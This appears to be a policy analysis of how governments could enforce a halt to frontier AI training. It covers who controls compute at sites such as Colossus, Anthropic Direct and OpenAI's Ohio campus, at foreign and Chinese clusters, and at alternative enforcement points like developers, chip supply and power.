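xAI built the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis in 2024 to train its own Grok models. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that in May 2026 SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, agreed to rent the entire site to Anthropic, with more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips.

Elon Musk said SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 because it had already moved its training to Colossus 2. An analyst quoted in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) thought Grok earned too little to fill the site. According to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), Bloomberg found that SpaceX also had a technical reason, because it ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. That supports the view that owners can't easily combine separate sites into one training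 cluster.

#### The contracts

The terms of Anthropic's chip deal with SpaceX have changed quickly. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. According to SpaceX's final prospectus, from June, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or roughly $44 billion to $46 billion in total, for about 325,000 chips at Colossus 1 and 2. Either company could leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months.

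Musk said in May that SpaceX had agreed to lease Colossus to Anthropic for only six months. The Standard could not find that term in the filing available at the time (*Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*). The final prospectus is consistent with Musk's claim, since three months plus 90 days' notice is about six months.

By October the maximum had risen to $120.5 billion. In its prospectus, Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, expected in December. The contracts now extend into 2029, and neither company can give notice until initial periods end in January and March 2027. After that, either can again give 90 days' notice.

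A 90-day notice period is far too long for a halt. In that time, Colossus 1 alone, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, could perform about 9×10²⁶ operations, nearly twice as many as were used to train Grok 4. A halt order would have to override the notice period explicitly, so that SpaceX could cut Anthropic off at once without breaking its contract.

#### What renting changes

Because Anthropic rents Colossus 1 from SpaceX, the government can turn to either company there. Anthropic can stop its own jobs, and SpaceX can cut off Anthropic's access. At Colossus 2, SpaceX is both provider and developer. In its first public prospectus, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), SpaceX said it was training Grok 5 there while also renting capacity to Anthropic.

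If an order applied only to Anthropic, the chips might simply go to another frontier run. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that if the contracts ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models. Google, one of those other customers, pays SpaceX about $920 million a month, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). At the price per chip in Anthropic's June contract, that would rent about 240,000 chips. So even Google, the largest owner of AI compute, now rents some from an outside provider.

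SpaceX would have a lot to lose by cutting Anthropic off. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was the unnamed customer that provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, or about $5 billion. Musk said in November that Anthropic could seek another 10 gigawatts (IBTimes UK, *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*, 2026).

Musk also says SpaceX can "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Roytburg could not establish whether the contract gives SpaceX that right. If it does, Musk may have clearer authority than the US government to stop a training run at Colossus 1 on safety grounds.

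### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic's prospectus of October 26 describes a newer approach called Anthropic Direct, in which the company leases chips directly and places them in dedicated data centers that other companies run for it. The first of these sites opened in 2026, and Anthropic expects the approach to provide a growing share of its compute.

Anthropic will own very little of its data center capacity. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and at the end of June it had $321.4 billion of signed leases that hadn't started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

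Landlords and developers provide the land and buildings. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the bitcoin miner TeraWulf has a 20-year lease with Anthropic for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, to be delivered in 2027 and 2028. At Abilene's ratio of compute to power, that would hold about 500,000 H100e. Another landlord will be Theseus Infrastructure, created to develop and operate sites for Anthropic alone. Funds run by the Australian firm Macquarie will own it jointly with GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* reported that Anthropic was also in early talks to lease up to a gigawatt from a developer majority-owned by the investment firm Apollo.

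Anthropic's partners secure the electricity, partly from on-site gas plants. Some of the electricity contracts last 20 years, and Anthropic pays the fuel costs, with no cap.

Anthropic now seems to lease most of its chips from financing companies, usually for five years, although it earlier ordered TPUs of its own. In the largest known arrangement, Broadcom supports $30 billion of the $34.5 billion of debt, according to Epoch AI.

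**Daily operation.** Fluidstack provides this at some sites, and Theseus will operate its own.

Anthropic decides which models to train, which jobs run on which chips, and when to move a job elsewhere. It also has a say in the buildings, because Theseus will tailor each site to Anthropic's needs.

Anthropic commits to buildings first and chips later. A halt that began before the chips arrived could prevent their installation, and checking whether chips have been installed is much easier than checking what running chips are doing. Anthropic generally arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so a government that required copies of its compute contracts would have plenty of warning.

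#### What the reported totals count

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from about $500 billion to $900 billion, mainly because they count different things. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* added up announced deals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the October prospectus as showing roughly $800 billion. The newest total, $900.9 billion, comes from a November 10 amendment covered in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

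| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $276 billion | Sean | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
| $517 billion | The Information | Compute deals over 11 months |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of contracts starting in 2026 and 2027, plus $125–150 billion of later capacity |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | Compute commitments in the October prospectus |
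| $895.4 billion | Cape Fear Advisors | All commitments in the November 2 amendment, including $213.8 billion that are conditional or that a party can end |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | Purchase and lease obligations in the November 10 amendment, mostly for computing |

Forlini's date for the $417 billion, December 31, 2025, is probably wrong. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic had only $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of unstarted leases on that date. The October prospectus also left the overall total blank and used overlapping measures, so readers who added them up could easily get different totals.

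These totals don't measure how much training Anthropic will do at sites it leases directly. Of the $900.9 billion, only $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and about half falls due after 2030. Forlini reports lease payments of $125.2 billion over five years for Anthropic Direct, or about $25 billion a year. At full delivery, Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year.

That could change soon. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter and plans to replace such purchases as its dedicated sites open. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to replace its SpaceX contracts first. If so, Anthropic would move from a provider that competes with it to operators that don't, and SpaceX would get back a very large number of chips to use for Grok.

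### OpenAI's leases

OpenAI has moved between renting and building. At Abilene, it rents Oracle's chips. It then took on a $30 billion site in Georgia, the first it designed and led itself, according to *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation* (Constantin, 2026). In August 2026, it signed a 20-year lease for a much larger campus in Ohio.

SB Energy, part of Japan's SoftBank, will own and operate the Ohio campus. It also plans to build a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). Constantin describes the project as 8 gigawatts rather than 10. The larger figure may refer to the power supply and the smaller one to the data centers, since OpenAI announced at least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure.

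The first 800 megawatts should open in 2028. That would be enough to run about a million H100e at Abilene's ratio of computing capacity to power, and newer chips would probably raise the number. Construction will continue through 2032. It isn't clear who will own the chips.

Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses, up to $105 billion, if OpenAI gives up the lease and nobody else takes it. SB Energy would therefore have less reason to resist a halt than most landlords with a single tenant. The guarantee would give Nvidia an added reason to resist, because it could have to pay SB Energy as well as lose chip sales.

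OpenAI may struggle to run more sites itself. Its data-center chief left in 2026, and another senior infrastructure manager moved to Meta with two colleagues. Uday Ruddarraju, who now leads the work, previously ran infrastructure at xAI.

### Who could stop the chips

The table shows who could stop the chips at each kind of site, either physically or by using a contract.

| Site | Developer | Operator | Landlord | Chip owner or lender | Power supplier |
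|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's and Meta's own sites | Google or Meta can stop single jobs | Same company | Usually the same company; at leased sites, after a breach | Usually the same company | Can cut off the site |
| Colossus 2, SpaceX's own training | SpaceX can stop single jobs | SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX | Can cut off the site |
| Colossus chips rented to Anthropic | Anthropic can stop single jobs | SpaceX can lock Anthropic out | SpaceX, on 90 days' notice from 2027 | SpaceX | Can cut off the site |
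| Anthropic Direct | Anthropic can stop single jobs | Fluidstack or Theseus can shut down machines | TeraWulf, Theseus or others, after a breach | Financing company, after a default | Utility or on-site gas plant can cut off the site |
| OpenAI in Ohio, from 2028 | OpenAI can stop single jobs | SB Energy can shut down buildings | SB Energy, after a breach | Owner not yet known | SB Energy's plant or the grid can cut off the site |

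The entries for landlords and lenders assume ordinary lease and loan terms, since most of these contracts aren't public. Neither group would help much in enforcing a halt, because they can normally act only when a tenant breaks its contract, and Anthropic could pay its rent on time whether it obeyed the halt or secretly defied it.

Operators are much more useful because their staff have access to the machines. They could disconnect the network or switch off racks within hours, and could let inspectors install power meters. At a dedicated site, a complete shutdown would affect only one developer's work. It would still be very disruptive if the site also served Claude's users, so an order could require Anthropic to keep large training clusters in separate buildings.

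A power supplier can shut down an entire data center but can't stop only a particular computing job. On-site generation could also let a data center run without the local utility, which then couldn't shut it down. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of gas plants that data-center developers plan to build for their own use.

In Ohio, SB Energy will be both operator and landlord, and will also own a power plant. One order to SB Energy could therefore replace separate orders to an operator, a landlord and a power plant owner, though the plant's grid connection might complicate cutting off the electricity.

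### A different recipient for the order

For Anthropic and OpenAI, direct leasing mostly changes which companies receive a halt order. It adds few companies to the dozen or so that a halt would need to cover by early 2028. Fluidstack is already among them, so the main additions would be Theseus, SB Energy and whoever runs the Kentucky site. A government should also send orders to the five frontier developers. Those orders would legally cover every chip the developers use, wherever they rent it, and would let the government check each provider against the developer renting from it.

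The law may even fit these arrangements slightly better. Existing AI laws put their duties on developers rather than cloud providers. SoftBank owns SB Energy and GIC will own part of Theseus, and this foreign ownership would strengthen the president's argument for acting under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, though only if the threat also came largely from abroad.

Detection of banned training would be somewhat less reliable in a developer-controlled data center than at a cloud provider. Fluidstack can measure power draw as Oracle can, but it may know less about traffic between the machines if Anthropic manages the network. Fluidstack also depends heavily on Anthropic, so it would be a less independent source of evidence than Microsoft.

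Google, Meta and SpaceX are the harder cases because a halt at their own sites would depend on honest reporting, employees willing to speak up, and government inspectors with their own meters. Inspectors could monitor a few dozen large sites, but they would need access before the halt began so that they had a record of normal activity to compare with what they found afterward.

OpenAI designed its Georgia site, which could become another such case if OpenAI also runs it. The government could prevent this by requiring every site above a certain size to have an outside operator that has its own power meters and can disconnect the machines. The Ohio campus would already have an outside operator, SB Energy, but Google and Meta would have to let another company into data centers they now run alone.

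## Do sovereign AI projects and Chinese data centers weaken the enforcement point?

US inspectors could visit Google's data centers in Iowa, but they would need a foreign government's permission to enter a data center in Abu Dhabi or Inner Mongolia, and China would be unlikely to give it. A US halt would probably still reach most large clusters outside China, because American companies run them or they depend on American chips, but it wouldn't reach those in China. The largest known Chinese cluster has the computing power of about 123,000 H100 chips. That is a twelfth of what SpaceX has at Colossus 2, but it is enough to train a model the size of Grok 4 in about four months.

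### American companies' data centers abroad

CoreWeave has about 20,000 Nvidia chips in southern Norway, with the computing power of about 51,000 H100s. Epoch AI's site data, republished by Globaia (2026), lists OpenAI as a user but labels this speculative. In 100 days, the cluster could perform about 1.7×10²⁶ operations, about a third of the total used to train Grok 4.

A US order to CoreWeave would cover its machines in Norway as well as those in Texas, because CoreWeave is an American company. CoreWeave could presumably comply from an office in the United States by revoking the customer's access. If Norway wanted the training run to continue, it would have to take control of the machines or get a court to order CoreWeave to restore access.

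Firmus, a non-American company, has a cluster of almost the same size in Melbourne. To stop a training run there, the US government would need an American customer it could act through, conditions on the chips' export, or Australia's help. The operator's nationality therefore matters more to a halt than the cluster's distance from Washington.

### State-backed projects that use American chips

#### The United Arab Emirates

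The largest of these projects, the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, has a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls it the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project.

No part of the UAE-US AI campus was operating in early December 2026. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that Khazna, G42's data-center company, had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was starting to commission them. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that Khazna was also about to deliver a separate 100-megawatt AI data center in Ajman.

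The two finished buildings belong to Stargate UAE, the campus's 1-gigawatt first phase. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) estimates that the two buildings will hold 253,000 H100e and the full gigawatt about 2 million around January 2028. It lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. When the partners announced the cluster in May 2025, they said OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, so two of the companies that could stop a training run there are American.

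The UAE needs US export licences for advanced AI chips. In return for access to the chips, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Epoch AI cites reported terms under which G42, Oracle or both can acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year.

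A Blackwell B300 chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, so one year's allowance roughly equals the 253,000 H100e that Epoch AI expects in the first two buildings. Filling the other 800 megawatts with the same chips would take another four years' allowance and bring the site to only about 1.3 million H100e. Epoch AI projects 2 million by early 2028, so it is presumably assuming more efficient chips, and perhaps a larger allowance. An allowance counted in chips permits more computing power with every new generation, so a licence meant to keep foreign clusters small should limit total operations per second instead.

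The war with Iran may change the plans for the Stargate UAE campus. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. Reuters reported in September that the UAE would probably build the later phases as a network of data centers around the country, some of them underground. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

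Spreading the chips out would make them less useful for a single training run, but underground halls would be harder to monitor by satellite. The first gigawatt, which is the part large enough to matter for a halt in 2028, will probably stay on one site.

#### Saudi Arabia, the European Union and India

Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, aims to have 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2030. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised Humain and G42 to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Each company's maximum is equivalent to about 88,000 H100 chips, enough for about 3×10²⁶ operations in 100 days. The same month, xAI announced that it would use a 500-megawatt data center built with Humain. SpaceX now owns xAI, so an order to SpaceX to halt training could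 cover one of the largest planned clusters in Saudi Arabia.

**The European Union.** The European Commission wants up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, run by public-private consortia. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share of the world's AI compute at about 5%. It assumes that if Europe decided in 2026 to add capacity, most of it would open only in 2030 or 2031, because large data centers take years to build. Existing public machines are much smaller. JUPITER, which Germany's Jülich research centre opened in 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. It could perform about 8×10²⁵ operations in 100 days, below the threshold in the revoked US order.

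**India.** By late 2025 the Indian government was subsidizing access to about 38,000 AI chips, but the chips belong to many private cloud companies and are in separate data centers. One of India's largest announced projects is a gigawatt-scale site that Google plans to build in Visakhapatnam, and an order to Google would cover it.

The US has more licence conditions to enforce in the Gulf than in Europe or India. Buyers in most EU countries and in India have generally not needed individual licences for Nvidia's chips.

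None of these state-backed projects is known to have a working cluster that could match today's frontier runs, the largest of which probably use between 10²⁷ and 5×10²⁷ operations. Stargate UAE will come close when its first buildings open, since their 253,000 H100e could perform about 9×10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

#### The Malaysian site with no known chip owner

The largest known AI data center outside the United States is a private site in Johor, Malaysia. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that it has had Nvidia chips equivalent to 584,000 H100s since October. Those chips could perform about 2×10²⁷ operations in 100 days, so the site could host a frontier training run today if one customer controlled all of it.

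DayOne, the operator, is based in Singapore. Its investors include the American firm Coatue and Indonesia's sovereign wealth fund, according to Converge Digest's *Singapore's DayOne Accelerates Growth with US$4.5 Billion Raise*. Epoch AI doesn't know who owns the chips. If an American company owns them, a US order could apply to it directly. If a Chinese company uses them, the November rule on remote access probably applies. Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* names ByteDance and Tencent among the Chinese companies building in the country, but that doesn't show who is using this site. The US government could presumably find out from Nvidia's sales records and the companies that supplied the servers.

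### How a US order could reach a foreign site

The fastest way to stop training at Stargate UAE is through the operator or user. OpenAI could stop its own training within minutes, and Oracle could probably lock OpenAI out. But if G42 owns the chips, it could give them to another developer or use them itself. A US order would therefore have to make OpenAI and Oracle stop work and forbid G42 to use the chips for another large run.

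The US can attach conditions to a chip licence, such as reporting who uses the chips, and can refuse further shipments if the buyer breaks them. It could also require a licence for large training runs on American chips abroad. Neither measure would switch off installed chips, but the threat of losing future shipments puts pressure on buyers that want more. This should work well on the UAE, which has received only a small part of the chips it wants for the campus.

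The enforcement point also works better while buyers have no good alternative. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad. If Huawei had chips to spare in a few years, a government that defied the US could buy them instead.

Nvidia could stop providing software updates, technical support and spare parts. Over months, the cluster would shrink as parts failed, and engineers would struggle to use newer methods. But a training run already under way could continue with the software already installed, so this would be too slow to enforce a halt by itself.

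The host government has the final say over what physically happens at a data center. The UAE could forbid Khazna to cut the power, keep American staff out, and have G42's engineers run the machines. The EU's Blocking Statute forbids European companies to comply with certain US sanctions, and the EU could try to extend that approach to a halt order. An Indian court could order an American provider to restore a customer's access, as Nayara requested.

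The UAE would lose a lot by refusing. It hosts US troops at an air base near Stargate UAE, Iran has just fired missiles at it, and it has given up its Chinese AI partners. European governments would lose less, but they have no large supplier of AI chips of their own. A host government seems most likely to refuse if it thinks the US is using a halt to favour American companies, for example by exempting clusters in the US.

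### China's share of the world's compute

The United States had roughly three-quarters of the performance of the world's known AI clusters in 2025 and China had about 15%, according to Epoch AI data cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). These shares are based on where the clusters are located and come from an incomplete list.

China's share has probably fallen since then. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide. China's government plans to invest about $295 billion in a national AI computing network over the five years to 2030, according to *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026* (Raymond, 2026). Chinese companies will add their own spending to that, but they also have trouble buying chips.

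*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 4% as much compute as Nvidia. One reason is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028, and to get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. Together those figures would put Huawei's output at about 1% of Nvidia's.

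American policy could change this quickly. If the US exported 3 million H200s to China in 2026, China would gain more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the exports would add about 3 million H100e, twice the compute of Colossus 2.

#### The largest known Chinese sites

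Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's flagship data center in Inner Mongolia has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts this at about 7% of the 1.11 million H100e that Colossus 2 had in November. A newer Epoch AI estimate gives Colossus 2 about 1.48 million H100e, which lowers the ratio to 5.5%. Another building at Horinger, due to open in late December, would bring it back to about 7%.

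Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a larger campus than Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, with 123,000 H100e of Huawei chips. VNET, a data-center company, runs it, and Epoch AI speculates that ByteDance owns and uses the chips. Epoch AI's data shows about 213,000 chips at a third site, but Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) puts their combined computing power at only 32,000 H100e because they are H20s, which Nvidia slowed down to meet US export rules.

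The three sites together have about 236,000 H100 equivalents, slightly less than the first two buildings of Stargate UAE should hold. Electricity isn't the main constraint, since Horinger already has 170 megawatts. But Abilene gets about 2.6 times as much peak compute per megawatt.

Chinese developers can train large models on domestic chips. Meituan, a food-delivery company, reports training a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for these chips as still unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, and to face higher costs when they can't.

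#### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Many of those Western chips are outside China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post estimate that Chinese companies have remote access to about 1 million H100e in foreign clouds in 2026 and will have 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

This is more than four times the compute of the three Chinese sites combined, and the US has some control over it. The estimate predates the November rule, which could prevent much of the expected growth. If the rule works, a US halt could leave Chinese developers mainly with the compute they have in China.

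### Beijing's leverage over its own companies

A few companies also own or run much of China's AI compute. Ulanqab, the city where VNET has its campus, is China's largest base for AI computing, and Alibaba Cloud operates nearly half of the city's data centers, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). Huawei and DeepSeek have also built computing infrastructure there. In the eastern city of Wuhu, Huawei and three state-owned telecom operators (China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom) will occupy a group of huge data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is converting farmland into data centers*.

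Orders to those four, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek would probably reach most of China's large clusters. A US halt must now cover about as many companies. The count is uncertain because Epoch AI can only guess who owns the chips at China's largest known site, and nobody outside China knows who holds smuggled chips.

Beijing has further advantages that Washington lacks. It owns some of the operators outright. Huawei is also the country's biggest AI chip developer, so one order to the company could stop much of the new domestic supply. Chinese courts are unlikely to suspend a government order, whereas an American judge suspended the Pentagon's ban on dealing with Anthropic. In September 2025 Chinese regulators reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop ordering one of Nvidia's chips, which suggests the government is willing to interfere directly in these companies' choice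 of hardware.

The Chinese government is also trying to link scattered data centers into one network using Huawei's technology. Tom's Hardware reports that the Wuhu sites should mainly speed up inference for nearby cities, so the network doesn't necessarily create a larger training cluster. But it would let the government see more clearly who is using the chips.

### The largest cluster beyond US reach

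The table uses the largest uncovered cluster as the yardstick for the main foreign sites. It assumes 40% utilisation for every chip, which is probably too high for Huawei's.

| Site | H100e in early December 2026 | Planned H100e | Operations in 100 days at planned size | Main US hold over the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 584,000 | 584,000 | 2.0×10²⁷ | Chip licences, and the chips' owner if American |
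| Stargate UAE | 0 | 2,021,000 around January 2028 | 6.9×10²⁷ | OpenAI, Oracle and chip licences |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, China | 123,000 | 388,000 by September 2027 | 1.3×10²⁷ | None over installed chips |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 81,000 | 141,000 by early 2028 | 4.8×10²⁶ | None over installed chips |
| DeepSeek's Ulanqab site, China | 0 | At least 80,000, from late 2027 | 2.7×10²⁶ | None over installed chips |

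The DeepSeek figure is a rough conversion. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) reports a plan for at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, each equivalent to about half an H100. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of about one gigawatt that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. Based on Epoch AI's power estimates for the same chip at Horinger, 160,000 chips would use less than a third of the site's power, leaving room for many more.

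If foreign governments cooperate with the US or give in to pressure, the largest known cluster beyond US reach has the computing power of 123,000 H100 chips now and will have that of 388,000 from September 2027. No larger Chinese site is known to be due in 2028, but the estimate for that year is less reliable because Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) includes planned sites only once construction has started, and its coverage is incomplete.

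If Malaysia and the UAE refused to cooperate, the figures would be much higher, at 584,000 H100e now and about 2 million in 2028. Stargate UAE would then be a greater problem for a halt than China, the more obvious rival, even though Stargate UAE uses American chips. The US could prevent this by capping the number of chips it licenses for each site before the site is built.

### Halting alone or together with China

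If the US, acting alone, halted frontier training at every site outside China, Chinese developers could keep training, and their largest cluster is due to roughly triple in size over the next year. By the same formula as before, they would match today's frontier in about 5 to 13 months if algorithmic progress is slow and 2 to 6 months if it is fast. The low end of each range assumes that today's largest runs use 10²⁷ operations, and the high end assumes 5×10²⁷. Weaker software would lengthen these times, and continued access to rented foreign chips would shorten them.

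A US-only halt would therefore gain limited time, which might be enough to fix a known safety problem or to negotiate. It would be a poor way to stop the technology for years, and American developers would have a strong argument that the government was giving away their lead. Supporters could reply that the US lead in compute is large enough to give up some of it, especially if the government also tightened export controls.

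Under an agreement, each government would give orders to its own companies, and Beijing seems at least as able to do this as Washington. The remaining compute would be in other countries, where few clusters are large enough for a frontier run. Those countries would also have trouble building more, because American and Chinese companies design nearly all AI chips.

The US would then want proof that Huawei wasn't secretly training at Horinger, and China would want the same proof about Google. Satellite images can't provide that proof, so each government would have to let foreigners inspect some of its most sensitive sites, under a treaty that sets out the methods. A US-only halt wouldn't require such inspections, because the US would be checking only its own companies.

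The two governments began discussing AI risks in autumn 2026. After a summit in September, the US announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that China, in its account, said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

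None of these reported commitments limits the size of training runs. On November 19 Trump told other foreign leaders that the US opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The incident channel could still help with a halt, because each government could use it to tell the other about a dangerous training run before deciding what to do.

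## Would another enforcement point work better?

Halting training through compute providers would currently require orders to about eight companies, under a law that Congress hasn't passed. Governments could instead order the AI developers to stop, restrict the production and sale of chips, cut off data centers' electricity, or make chip companies build limits into their products.

None of these alternatives could fully replace the providers. An order to developers comes closest, because it would work at least as fast and disrupt less permitted work. But the government would have to rely on the developers' own accounts of much of what they did.

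| Enforcement point | Time to take effect | Reaches installed chips? | Parties to bind | Spares permitted uses? | What has to exist first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute providers | Hours to days | Yes | About 8 now, about 12 by early 2028 | Mostly, with monitoring or divided networks | A new law, inspectors and power meters |
| Developers | Minutes to hours | Yes, every chip they use | 5 leading developers, plus any newcomers | Yes | A new law and a way to check compliance |
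| Chip production and sales | Months to years | No | 1 to 3 companies at many steps | Only if governments track chips instead of banning them | A chip registry and foreign cooperation |
| Sites and electricity | Hours | Yes | The power supplier of each large site, probably dozens | No | A list of sites and authority to disconnect them |
| Limits built into chips | About a year for weak versions, 5 to 8 years for strong ones | Only after an update or retrofit | A few chip designers, plus every owner of older chips | Depends on the mechanism | Years of research for the strong versions |

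### Ordering the developers to stop

A government plausibly doesn't need the providers, because it could regulate the developers directly. The five leading US developers are well known. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that international regulation of frontier AI can focus on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies. Each frontier run takes months and a large part of a company's compute, so each company can do only one or two a year, and a regulator would have few projects to follow.

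One order to OpenAI would cover every chip it uses. OpenAI also knows which of its jobs are training, so nobody would have to infer this from power readings. It could stop the forbidden run without shutting down ChatGPT.

The government could enforce much of a halt through ordinary law, by demanding records, protecting whistleblowers and prosecuting anyone who lied. And when Google and Meta train models in their own data centers, there is no separate provider that the government could order to cut them off.

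But providers offer three things that an order to developers lacks.

If only OpenAI has to report, most of the evidence that it has stopped frontier training comes from OpenAI itself. Governments could independently check such claims against outside providers' records for about half of the compute that frontier developers use.

Chip owners give governments a second way to stop a training run if the developer defies an order. If OpenAI did so, Oracle could lock it out of the Abilene data center within hours. Fines and prosecutions take months, and OpenAI could train a model the size of Grok 4 there in about two weeks.

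**Chip owners may know about developers that the government isn't watching.** A government with a list of five AI labs could easily miss a company such as Meituan, which delivers food but also trains large models. Whoever rented Meituan the chips would know that it had a very large cluster.

Newcomers would matter more during a halt than they do now. Belfield expects frontier runs to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars, which would put them out of almost every company's reach, but a halt would stop that rise. Under a halt at 10²⁶ operations, a newcomer would need about 29,000 H100s for 100 days to reach the limit. At an assumed $2.50 per H100-hour, that costs about $174 million. If better methods cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year, the same capability would cost about $19 million two years later.

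In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim and colleagues point out that cheaper training matters less as long as scaling keeps improving models, because a small number of companies will still have the most capable ones. This reasoning doesn't apply during a halt, when those companies can't scale.

Belfield proposes usage reports and audits for the largest data centers, so this plan doesn't rely on developers' honesty either. In one version, an auditor sends small cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared run can't answer in time, and the auditor learns only whether the chip was in use. Belfield would also penalise data centers responsible for an unauthorised run, and let companies build up large numbers of advanced chips only if they accepted oversight.

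The best approach seems to be to order the developers to stop, and to order the providers to confirm that they have stopped and cut off any that refuse. This would give governments a second source of evidence while adding only two companies to the list of recipients, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Meta and SpaceX are already among the eight or so companies that need orders because they own chips.

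### Restricting chip production and sales

Few companies make the parts that every advanced AI chip needs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and that only two or three plants can run the process used to make most AI chips. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) dominate high-bandwidth memory. By comparison, each item on the international control list for nuclear technology has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to Belfield.

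This is the most concentrated part of the chain, but stopping supply here would be the slowest way to affect training, because chips already installed would keep running. It would mainly help a halt last longer, and by the earlier estimate it would add little time if algorithmic progress is fast.

A ban on production would also hurt every other use of AI chips, while tracking the chips would do much less damage. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a system in which inspectors follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data center, and governments normally refuse transfers to anyone outside the system. Production would stop only at factories that inspectors couldn't track. Stopping production there becomes less reliable as the limit on training falls, because a small secret factory could then make enough chips for a prohibited training run. Even so, according to the paper, such a factory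 would probably be larger and easier to find than a hidden data center of the relevant size.

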